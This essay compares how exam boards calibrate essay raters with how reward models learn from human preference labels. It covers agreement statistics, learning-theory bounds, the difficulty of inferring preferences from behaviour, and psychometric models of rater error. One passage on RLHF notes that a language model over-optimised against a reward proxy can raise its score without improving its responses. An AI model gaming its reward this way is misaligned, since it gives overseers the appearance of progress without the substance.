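# Rater calibration and how much supervision it takes to learn human values

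## What rater calibration is and what it can tell us about learning values

Rater calibration is the training, testing and checking by which an organisation gets many people to judge by the same criteria. Exam boards depend on it, because an essay has no answer key and its score would otherwise vary with whoever happened to read it. Social media companies do something similar with the people who decide which posts break their rules. So do AI developers with their annotators, the people whose judgments of a model's responses go into its training. (Forecasters use the word differently: a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Rater calibration is a separate matter.)

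Rater training can be brief. Scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what school pupils know, study a scoring guide and some example papers, practise, and then qualify on two sets of 10 to 12 papers, according to *Qualifying Sets* (2008), a page from NCES, the statistics agency that runs the survey. *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) found that some novices qualified after 20 essays. Developers have trained reward models, which learn to predict which responses people prefer, on anywhere from thousands to millions of comparisons. On the face of it, raters and reward models are both learning somebody else's standard, and the reward models need far more examples to do it.

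Several differences between essay raters and reward models weaken that comparison. An essay rater usually qualifies for one question at a time, whereas a reward model may have to judge poems, computer code and medical advice. A comparison between two responses also provides much less information than a scored essay with an explanation. Raters are also selected. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the Massachusetts education department, lists a four-year college degree and relevant coursework as minimum requirements for scorers, and a scorer who fails the qualifying set twice cannot score that question. The "few dozen examples" figure therefore describes only the people who passed. Most importantly, those people have spent years reading and writing essays for teachers whose idea of good writing was probably close to the exam board's. They may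 need few examples because they already know most of the standard before training.

### The calibration cycle

The cycle begins with a rubric, the written criteria for each score. Rubrics can be less detailed than an outsider would expect. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, includes a case study with a summary rubric. Under that rubric, an essay earns a 5 if it is well articulated and conveys its meaning clearly, and a 4 if it is "generally well-developed" and "somewhat conveys meaning". Raters also had fuller guidelines, but it is hard to see how anyone could score a borderline essay from those phrases alone.

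Clearer rubric wording helps raters agree. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version required the relevant concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement by up to 30%. They can also change what the test measures. A student might now supply both details without explaining anything thoroughly, so the board has to check that the revised rubric still serves the purpose of the question.

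Next, experienced scorers choose anchors, which are real responses that illustrate each score. A panel agrees on a reference score for each anchor. McCaffrey and colleagues want the collection to cover different styles and approaches at each score, and to include unusual responses such as off-topic answers. For some subjects, NCES also includes strong and weak examples of the same score in its qualifying sets, which gives scorers some idea of where the boundaries between scores are.

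Training then moves from the descriptions of the scores to examples. NCES's *Training Packets* (2008) describes NAEP sessions in which the trainer reads the question and the description of each score aloud, then takes the group through the anchors and the practice papers. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010), an account of the process at ETS, adds that trainees score some papers on their own, after which the leader polls them for their scores and explains the reasoning behind the reference scores. A trainee who gave a 3 to a paper with a reference score of 4 thus learns what he or she overlooked, as well as that the score was wrong.

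Raters take a qualifying test before live scoring. NAEP requires 90% exact agreement with the reference scores on 2-point items, 80% on 3-point items and 70% on 4- to 6-point items, where the larger number of possible scores makes exact agreement harder. McClellan writes that at ETS, a rater who falls short gets more training and one more attempt, and a rater who fails again can't score during that shift.

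Supervision continues after raters pass. Supervisors mix responses with known scores into the ordinary workload, disguising them as far as possible so that raters score them as they normally would. In the case studies in McCaffrey and colleagues, these made up one in every 20 responses for an experienced group of raters and one in every 10 for a group that scored only intermittently. A wrong score leads to a conversation with the scoring leader, and persistent errors can lead to dismissal and rescoring. ETS raters also recalibrate at the start of each shift by passing another test. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) explain in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* that this is meant to control drift, meaning changes in how raters interpret and use unchanged criteria.

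### Agreement and accuracy

Two raters are in exact agreement when they give a response the same score and in adjacent agreement when their scores differ by one point. On one question in MTEL, the Massachusetts licensing tests for teachers, scorers agreed exactly 67.4% of the time and were adjacent another 31.3%. The combined figure of almost 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater can score well on this measure without judging the responses at all. Suppose rater A scores 100 essays on a three-point scale and gives 20 of them a 1, 60 a 2 and 20 a 3. A second rater who gave every essay a 2 without reading any would match A exactly on 60 essays and be one point away on the other 40.

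Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement. Its formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed rate of exact agreement and Pe is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. For the colleague who never reads the essays, Po and Pe are both 0.60 and kappa is zero. Now take a conscientious rater B, with invented figures close to the MTEL ones:

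| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| A gives 2 | 8 | 44 | 8 | 60 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| B's total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the exact agreements, 12 + 44 + 12, so Po is 0.68. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' shares for each score and adding the results: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.43. This puts the raters less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, even though their scores never differ by more than one point.

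Plain kappa treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 3 as no worse than one between 1 and 2. Exam boards therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, as Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) explains. The weighted kappa for the table above is 0.60, because no disagreement is larger than one point. People often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

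A and B could both be wrong even if their kappa is high. If they both mistake length for quality, they will agree with each other but overrate long essays. McClellan makes this point about double scoring, in which two people score the same response. Double scoring can show that raters are consistent with each other, but only a comparison with reference scores can show whether they are applying the rubric correctly.

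The accuracy check also has a weakness. McClellan notes that few responses have known scores and that experts choose them because they are clear examples. Borderline essays appear mainly in the random sample that two people score. A rater could therefore score the clear examples accurately but draw the line between a 3 and a 4 differently from other raters, which is a good reason to run both checks.

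In practice, a reference score is correct because a panel of experts agreed on it, so accuracy here means agreement with the people whose judgment defines the standard. Experts can still revise a reference score. In one of the case studies in McCaffrey and colleagues, if exact agreement on a pre-scored response is below 60%, an expert reviews the response again and sometimes decides that the reference score was wrong.

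### How language models learn from preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The model learns a great deal but remains poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. When Lambert gave it the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeding. Developers usually train such a model on examples of questions with good answers before training it on preferences.

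A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers like this format partly because people find it easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. The label only compares the two responses, which may both be bad, so a pair has no equivalent of an anchor's agreed score. The number of pairs can also be a misleading measure of supervision. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project asked people to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 closely related pairs. In other projects, annotators have marked how strongly they prefer one response, and developers have reduced this to a simple choice before training on it.

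The reward model turns those choices into scores. It is typically a language model with an added component that outputs one number, r, for a response. The standard method assumes, following a statistical model named after Bradley and Terry, that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A 4 on an essay rubric, by contrast, is supposed to mean something by itself. The method is simple, but good data for it is slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

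In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. If training optimizes it too heavily, scores can keep rising after the responses stop improving, so developers add constraints that keep the model close to its starting point.

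In this process, the annotators and the reward model are both counterparts of the essay rater. The annotators learn a developer's criteria from instructions, and the reward model then learns from their labels. If the annotators misunderstand the instructions, the reward model can learn the same mistake, even if it fits their labels very well.

### How much supervision, and for what

The puzzle about sample sizes conflates how much supervision a learner needs to adopt a given standard with how much it took to produce a learner capable of adopting it. A NAEP scorer adopts the standard with a scoring guide, a training session and tens of papers. Becoming capable of that took learning to speak and read, years of school, and all the occasions on which someone praised or corrected the future scorer's own work. For a reward model, the corresponding quantities are the preference pairs and the pretraining.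 It would be a mistake to compare a rater's training session with all of a model's training, or to treat preference data as everything a model has learned from.

A count of labels can leave out most of the computing that goes into training a model. Lambert reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model and 2.8 million on pretraining the model underneath, so reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total. These figures are only a rough guide to preference learning, because R1 is best known for training on answers that a computer can check, and Lambert expects the share of computing used after pretraining to keep growing. Processor hours also don't measure human supervision.

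Raters who need only a few examples may therefore be learning the criteria efficiently, or they may have had little left to learn. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing raters with less relevant prior knowledge, for instance by teaching people unfamiliar criteria or by recruiting raters whose schooling gave them different ones.

### Scoring essays and holding values

A qualifying test measures whether raters can reproduce a standard, not whether they care about it or would act on it outside work. A rater can apply a rubric perfectly and still think it foolish. Similarly, a reward model might predict people's moral judgments accurately, but that would not settle how a language model trained against it will behave in a new situation. The word "value" makes it easier to confuse predicting moral judgments with acting on them. Lambert points out that in reinforcement learning it means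 a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it often means a moral principle.

Essay scoring can shed light on a narrower part of value learning: learning someone else's criteria for judging. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) helps mark the boundary of this part by distinguishing three roles that annotators might play. In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A typical instruction would be to choose the response that best fits company policy. The designers' relationship with these annotators is much like an exam board's with its raters, because the designers can supply reference scores and overrule anyone who departs from them.

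Rater calibration fits less well when annotators provide evidence. An annotator with medical training may know better than the designers whether an answer is true, and a broad sample of the public may reveal what most people find offensive. Overruling such annotators because they disagree would throw away the information the designers wanted. In the third role, annotators have an authority that exam boards don't give their raters, because the annotators represent a population with some right to decide how the system should behave.

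The right response to a low kappa depends on the annotators' role. If they are supposed to extend a company's policy, low agreement suggests unclear instructions or poor training, and recalibration is sensible. But the disagreement may be accurate if they are representing a divided public, and training it away would falsify the result. Coyne recommends breaking annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. Methods from essay scoring might then suit a project's labels for compliance with a house style but be quite wrong for its labels on a contested moral question.

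## Why prior knowledge lowers the number of labels a learner needs

In a simple model from learning theory, a rater starts with a list of candidate rules, any of which might be the intended standard. Each labelled example eliminates the candidates that would have given it a different label. Prior knowledge shortens the starting list, so a rater with more of it has less left to learn and needs fewer examples.

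Computer scientists call this framework probably approximately correct learning, and UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory Part 2*, a set of course slides, credits it to a 1984 paper by Valiant. When the list is finite and the labels contain no mistakes, the following number of labels is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, H is the list of candidate rules, |H| is its length, and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner accepts an error rate of up to ε on new cases, and a probability δ that an unlucky sample will leave it with a rule that has a higher error rate. The result assumes that the correct rule is on the list and that the examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will later judge. The learner may then choose any rule that fits all the labels.

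*Consistency, Compression, and Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a short proof of the formula. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases has at most a 1 − ε chance of matching one random label, and so at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of matching all m. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them matches all m labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

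Suppose a learner has to reproduce an exam board's pass/fail decisions with at most 10% errors (ε = 0.1), and a 5% chance of missing that target is acceptable (δ = 0.05). With 2^1000 candidate rules, ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so roughly (693 + 3)/0.1 = 6,960 labels are enough. If prior knowledge has already reduced the list to 2^10 (1,024) rules, about 100 labels are enough. The label count depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so halving the list saves only about seven labels. Prior knowledge can produce a gap as large as the one between raters and reward models, but only if it eliminates nearly all the candidates.

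In practice, prior knowledge often makes some rules seem likelier than others instead of simply ruling some out. The learner then first tries the likeliest rule that fits the labels so far. If it initially gives the correct rule probability P, ln(1/P) replaces ln|H| in the formula. About 100 labels are therefore enough to learn a rule that the learner initially gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, no matter how many other rules it could have considered. But a learner that starts out thinking the correct rule extremely improbable may need thousands of labels, and one that has ruled it out will never find it. An experienced teacher with firm views about essays could therefore, in principle, be harder to train than a novice.

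With noisy labels, a single mismatch no longer eliminates a rule, because the label might be wrong. The learner has to compare error rates instead, which take many examples to estimate. The corresponding bound has 1/(2ε²) in place of 1/ε, which raises the two figures to about 34,800 and 500. The guarantee is also weaker, namely that the chosen rule's error rate on new cases will be at most ten percentage points above its error rate on the sample.

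These figures are upper limits, and a real learner may need far fewer labels. They hold for any mix of examples and for the unluckiest choice among the rules that fit, and the proof adds up the bad rules' chances of fitting every label as if no two could do so together. If a learner can already rank essays from worst to best and only has to find the pass mark, 37 random labels are enough for the same ε and δ, even with 2^1000 possible pass marks, because one label can rule out a whole range of them. A trainer who picks the examples can use even fewer, by showing an essay that barely passes and one that barely fails. So we can't reliably estimate how much a rater already knew from the rater's 20 practice essays.

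### How much information a label carries

The sample bound gives a sufficient number of labels, and counting the information in each label gives a minimum. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a comparison between two responses carries at most 1 bit. A score on a six-point scale carries at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Identifying one rule among 2^1000 takes 1,000 bits, and therefore at least 1,000 comparisons or 387 six-point scores. Some of the novices in Attali's study qualified after 20 essays, whose scores could have given them at most 52 bits.

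Actual labels carry less information than the maximum, even when raters make no mistakes. A rater who gives 20% of essays a 1, 60% a 2 and 20% a 3 conveys 1.37 bits per score, while the maximum for a three-point scale is 1.58. If the learner can already predict a comparison with 90% confidence, seeing the answer adds less than half a bit on average. Labels can also contain some of the same information. The 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking of nine responses carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders.

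A ceiling of 52 bits means that raters can't be building the standard from nothing. To judge whether an essay conveys its meaning clearly, a rater has to know what thousands of words mean, and 52 bits is less than one bit per word. A learner can only use the scores from a short session to choose among standards it can already represent. But 52 bits could be enough to identify one standard among nearly 4 quadrillion, so the ceiling doesn't show that raters arrive with the standard almost complete.

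Human raters learn from written guidance as well as scores. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of scoring guidance may contain over 1,000 bits, many times more than the scores on 20 essays. An explanation can also rule out more scoring rules than a score alone. "This essay gets a 3 because its second example contradicts its argument" eliminates every rule that ignores contradictions, whereas the 3 alone could have many causes. Because human raters get much of their supervision in words, counting only labels makes them seem to need less supervision than they do.

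But written guidance helps only raters who can interpret it. A rater who reads no English would learn nothing from the page of guidance and little from the example essays. Language models that learn written rubrics from as few as 70 preference pairs also depend on being able to interpret text.

### Learning what kind of rule to expect

A learner may get its short list of candidates from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, describe how a learner can acquire an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of rule to expect. They borrow the term, and an example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. You empty several bags of marbles and find that some contain only black marbles and others only white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably conclude that the whole bag is black. One marble would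 normally be poor evidence for that, but you have learned from the earlier bags to expect all the marbles in a bag to be the same colour.

In the model, β is the share of black marbles across all the bags, and α describes how mixed a typical bag is, with a low α meaning that most bags are nearly all one colour. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in it is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

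Let β be 0.5. After drawing one black marble, a learner with α = 1 expects the bag to be 75% black. If earlier bags have lowered α to 0.02, the same marble raises the estimate to 99%, and if they have raised α to 10, the estimate is only 55%. How much the learner infers from one example depends almost entirely on the bags it has already seen.

In an older experiment, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but not that most were obese. Kemp and colleagues compared the model with these answers and found that it behaved similarly after receiving data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes. Its estimate for skin colour was 99%, and one member of the new tribe was almost as informative as 20. A version that could not learn across tribes stayed at 75%.

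Toddlers seem to acquire overhypotheses too. In a study by Linda Smith and colleagues that the model also reproduces, 17-month-olds learned names for four made-up categories of object, with two examples of each. The two examples shared a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. When later shown an object from a new category and asked which of three others belonged with it, the children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a replication, at an age when children don't normally favour shape. They also learned more object names outside the laboratory. The training used only eight objects, though it lasted eight weeks. Children who had the same training without the names did not extend the lesson to new categories, whereas the model predicts that they would, provided they understood which objects belonged together.

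In Kemp and colleagues' model, a learner who sees 64 marbles best learns that each bag holds a single colour when two are drawn from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags leaves the learner unsure about other bags, and drawing one from each of 64 doesn't show how mixed any bag is. If essays work at all like marbles, raters who will score many different questions should train on a few essays from each of many questions. The model gives some reason to think so, but this is an extrapolation.

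Overhypotheses help explain how a rater can learn a new rubric quickly, but learning them takes earlier examples and prior assumptions. Someone has to supply the earlier bags, and the model needs a top-level assumption about which values of α are plausible. It must also already be able to recognise a new shape as a shape. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

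Values are also hard to learn because people don't always act on them. An annotator who keeps choosing the longer of two answers may value thoroughness, or may value accuracy but be too tired to check it and fall back on length. The choices would look the same either way, but a developer would want a model to learn only the preference for thoroughness.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that observing behaviour isn't enough to determine what a person wants. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof defines a planner that produces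 π whatever the reward function is. More observations don't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual way of choosing among many explanations, which is to prefer the simplest, favours absurd ones when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Among the simplest are that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that the person wants only to do whatever he or she in fact does. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart, with a program of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against it. Since people can judge each other's preferences, and often agree about them, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they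 did not get from observation.

The shared assumptions could be modest. Suppose a learner is undecided between a standard that rewards concise essays and one that rewards long essays. The trainer is either sincere, applying the standard correctly 90% of the time, or perverse, applying it backwards 90% of the time. The trainer prefers the concise essay in nine pairs out of ten. A sincere trainer who rewards concision and a perverse one who rewards length would produce those choices with the same probability, so a learner who began 99% sure that the trainer was sincere will end up 99% sure that the standard rewards concision. The labels can move the learner from undecided to 99% sure only because it already trusts the trainer. Thousands more labels in the same proportion would leave that figure at 99%.

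Essay raters can make this assumption without thinking about it. They also have less to learn, because they only need to reproduce the panel's reference scores, including any bias the panel had toward long essays. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is much more troubling when the aim is to learn what people would want if they weren't making mistakes.

Reward models handle annotators' mistakes by assuming, through the Bradley–Terry formula, that errors are random and most common when two responses are nearly equal in quality. This is a form of what economists and computer scientists call noisy rationality. Collecting enough labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If most annotators fall back on length when they are tired, more labels from them will only reinforce the reward model's estimate that people like length.

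Physicists can test theories by what they predict, but two accounts of a person's preferences may predict identical behaviour and still recommend opposite ways of helping. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument proves too much, since a physicist could also explain every observation with a "law" that whatever happened had to happen, and physics has survived. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong draws a similar distinction between predicting what people do and attributing preferences to them to find out what would satisfy them.

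I find a narrower objection more persuasive.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that judgments of rationality are intricate and vary between cultures and even within one person. This shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the mirror image would remain a problem.

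Language models may need less supervision to learn human values than the theorem suggests. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong allows that an AI that already understands human concepts might need only a short reference to the right ones. Pretraining text contains many explanations of what someone really wanted and why they failed to get it. A model that can predict such explanations would still need an instruction to rely on them, but giving that instruction takes far less supervision than providing a large set of labels.

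### Why a written rule isn't enough

An exam board could try to depend less on shared assumptions by writing more of them down. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to think the board could never finish. A written rule does not determine how it should be applied, and each interpretation of it "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". A rater who wonders whether an anecdote counts as a "supporting detail" can look up a definition, but then has to apply the definition, and may wonder about its terms too.

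The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Saul Kripke's famous version of the problem. In it, a person has never added numbers as large as 57, so all of their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same answers for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition, so that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. The same question applies to a rater's practice scores, which might fit both the rubric and a rule that follows the rubric for every topic in the practice set but gives a 2 to an essay on any other topic.

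No sane rater would adopt that rule, and Wittgenstein's answer starts from facts like this. People learn a rule from examples, practice and correction, then carry on in the way that seems obvious to them. They don't normally compare possible interpretations and choose one, and if asked to justify each step, they soon run out of reasons. Nor is the teacher holding back a fuller version of the rule. As Wittgenstein puts it, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself." Teaching works because pupils tend to react alike. The encyclopedia's entry on *Private Language* gives the example that most children look at an object when someone points to it, while cats respond in all sorts of ways.

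Wittgenstein concludes that communication requires agreement "in judgments" as well as in definitions. In essay scoring, this means that two raters who accept every word of a rubric share a standard only if they also agree about many actual essays. Much of that agreement has to exist before training, or the anchor essays would mean different things to them. Philosophers dispute how far Wittgenstein meant to go. Norman Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on language and rules*, defends the view that following a rule requires a community whose members act alike, against criticism from Peter Hacker. The point about raters depends only on the weaker claim that training requires similar reactions.

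David Lewis raised a serious objection, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some rules are objectively more natural than others. Addition treats all numbers alike, while quaddition has an arbitrary exception, so addition is the better candidate for what someone meant. If Lewis is right, raters might converge on a standard because it is the natural one, and a learner with a completely different background could converge on it too, without any prior agreement among people.

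Paul Boghossian replies that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Essay standards pose a more ordinary problem for Lewis's view. Raters disagree about how much originality should make up for poor organisation, and no answer is obviously more natural than the others. Naturalness may well exclude a rubric with a bizarre exception for unfamiliar topics, but raters seldom disagree about rules like that.

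## How psychometric models separate shared criteria from rater error

Two raters who weigh originality differently will put some essays in a different order. Raters who agree on the order can still give different scores, because one expects more of a 4 than the other. A tired rater might give the same essay a 3 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon. All three lower exact agreement, but only the raters who weigh originality differently disagree about what makes an essay good. Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, offers ways to tell these sources of disagreement apart.

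### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model explains each score by the quality of the work, the severity of the rater, the difficulty of the criterion and the position of the score on the scale:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold(k)

The left side of the equation is the log-odds that a rater gives score k rather than the score just below it. Each criterion has its own difficulty. For example, high scores may be harder to get on grammar than on content. Each step up the scale also has its own threshold. The unit is the logit, and one extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

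Take a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, a single criterion of difficulty 0, and two raters with severities of 1 and −1. For an essay of quality 0, the severe rater's log-odds are 1 for a 2 over a 1, −1 for a 3 over a 2, and −3 for a 4 over a 3. The likeliest score is therefore a 2, with a probability of 57%. The same calculation for three essays gives:

| Quality of essay | Severe rater's likeliest score | Lenient rater's likeliest score |
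|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

These raters would give the middle essay the same score only 24% of the time, yet they rank the essays identically. For every essay and every step on the scale, the lenient rater's odds of giving the higher score are about 7.4 times the severe rater's. In this model, raters share criteria when this ratio is constant across essays and steps. A supervisor can correct for the difference by estimating that one number, which should take far fewer examples than teaching a rater what good writing is.

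Something close to this happened in TestDaF, a German test for foreign applicants to German universities. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute analysed the scores that 18 trained raters gave to 307 essays. Raters 13 and 03 gave the same level to only five of the 21 essays they both scored. Rater 03 never gave an essay a lower level than Rater 13 did, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. In the model, their severity differed by 4.1 logits, or about one level on the test's four-level scale. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 60% of the essays they both scored, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. Only one of the 14 pairs in the analysis agreed more often, yet Raters 13 and 16 were the two harshest in the group.

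Severity differences of this size affect candidates' results. In an earlier study, *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes (2005) found that the severity of 29 writing raters spanned 4.26 logits despite extensive training. Moving an essay from the most lenient rater to the harshest would divide its odds of getting the higher rather than the lower of two neighbouring scores by about 70. Eckes then calculated the score each candidate could expect from a rater of average severity, which changed the writing level of 13.5% of candidates. One candidate scored by the harshest rater in the group would have moved up to the top level, and another scored by two very lenient raters would have moved down from it.

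The basic formula has no term for a rater who likes a particular essay more than other raters do, or who is unusually strict about grammar. Analysts look for such patterns by comparing actual scores with the ones the model predicts. When Eckes did this, scores differed substantially from the predictions in 37.9% of the pairings of a rater with a criterion, but in only 3.6% of the pairings of a rater with a candidate. The lower figure doesn't show that raters mostly agreed about candidates, because each pairing with a candidate had just three scores, while each pairing with a criterion had nearly 90 on average, so the test for criteria could detect much smaller differences.

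Raters' deviations on individual criteria may also matter less than they seem to. A rater who is harsher about grammar with every candidate has a different idea of good grammar, but will still rank candidates much as a colleague would once the three criteria are averaged. The ranking changes only if the rater gives grammar more weight or reacts unusually to certain essays.

Tim McNamara, a language-testing researcher whom Eckes quotes, concluded in 1996 that training should aim to make raters consistent with themselves, and that testers should accept stable differences in severity and compensate for them. This is a sensible division of labour as long as severity really is stable. (It can drift, and then the correction goes out of date.)

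### Splitting the variance of scores

Generalizability theory describes a score as the sum of the overall average, an amount for the essay, an amount for the rater, an amount for that rater's particular reaction to that essay, and random error. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, so an analyst can say what share comes from each.

Differing criteria show up in the interaction, which is a rater's particular reaction to an essay. Suppose a severe rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives them 2, 3 and 4. They never give an essay the same score, but their difference in severity (half a point below average and half a point above) accounts for all of the disagreement, so the interaction is zero. Two other raters give the essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. They agree on the third essay and are equally severe on average, but they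 disagree about which of the first two is better. Adjusting for severity would not remove this disagreement, because all of it is in the interaction.

An unusual score could reflect a rater's different criteria, but it could also be random error. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains that when each rater scores each piece of work only once, analysts can't separate the interaction between rater and work from error. They can only estimate the sum of the two, called the residual. To separate them, the same raters would have to score the same work again, preferably without realising it. A rater with different criteria would repeat the unusual score, while a rater who made a slip probably wouldn't. Few studies do this, so the residual usually gives an upper limit on how far raters' criteria differ.

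Whether rater severity counts as error depends on how the organisation uses the scores. For example, essays might account for 50% of the variance in scores, rater severity for 20% and the residual for 30%. If one rater scores everyone and only the ranking matters, severity doesn't count as error because it affects everyone equally, and the reliability of a single score is 50/(50 + 30), or about 0.63. If candidates get different raters, some will get more lenient ones than others. ACT, a US testing organisation, points out that the calculation must then include severity as a source of error. Reliability in this example falls to 50/100, or 0.5.

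Eckes notes that people commonly see generalizability theory and Rasch-type models as diverging traditions, the first concerned with observed scores and the second with the ability behind them. Researchers have since combined the two, and they serve much the same purpose in separating shared criteria from rater error.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

*Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings* (Hoyt and Kerns, 1999) gives the broadest estimate, based on 79 generalizability studies from psychological research. On average, 37% of the variance in ratings came from two kinds of rater bias: differences in how raters interpreted the scale and in how they evaluated the same person. Only the second is a sign of differing criteria, so 37% overstates how much the raters disagreed about what they were judging.

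The average also covers tasks with very different amounts of bias. Ratings of explicit attributes, such as counts of how often something happened, had negligible bias. Eckes reports that the figure rose to 49% when raters had to infer something, such as a personality trait or an overall level of achievement. Training reduced the bias in these ratings but did not eliminate it.

A reading test from PISA, the international survey of school pupils, fits the same pattern. Four raters in each country scored answers to 15 questions about retrieving information from a text. In the five countries that Verhelst lists, rater severity and the interactions of raters with students and with questions together explained less than 0.5% of the variance, and the residual made up 3% to 8%. Verhelst credits much of this to carefully written scoring rules and checks that raters followed them, but warns that unsystematic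 disagreement could still have been considerable. The type of question must have helped too, since it is easier to write a rule for whether a student found the right fact than for whether an essay is well developed. Judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful seems closer to judging an essay.

### How many raters to average

If an organisation can't get its raters to agree, it can average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability ρ of one:

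reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging scores from k raters does not change the variance that comes from the essays, but it divides the variance from independent rater error by k. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the two variances are equal for one rater. Four raters reduce the error variance to a quarter, which gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes nine raters and reaching 0.95 takes 19, so each of these improvements takes more additional raters than the one before.

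The number of raters needed is sensitive to ρ, which people often estimate from a small pilot. *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient* therefore recommends calculating it from the lower end of the confidence interval for ρ. If a pilot gives 0.5 but the true value could plausibly be 0.3, reaching a reliability of 0.8 might take ten raters instead of four.

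Averaging also reduces errors that a severity correction can't. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* examined five years of essay scores, with two raters per essay. It estimated that half the scores were at least 2 points away from what the essay deserved, and a tenth were at least 5 points away. Correcting for each rater's bias would reduce those figures to about 1.5 and 4 points. Most of the error came from raters' inconsistency, so adjusting only for severity would leave most of it in place.

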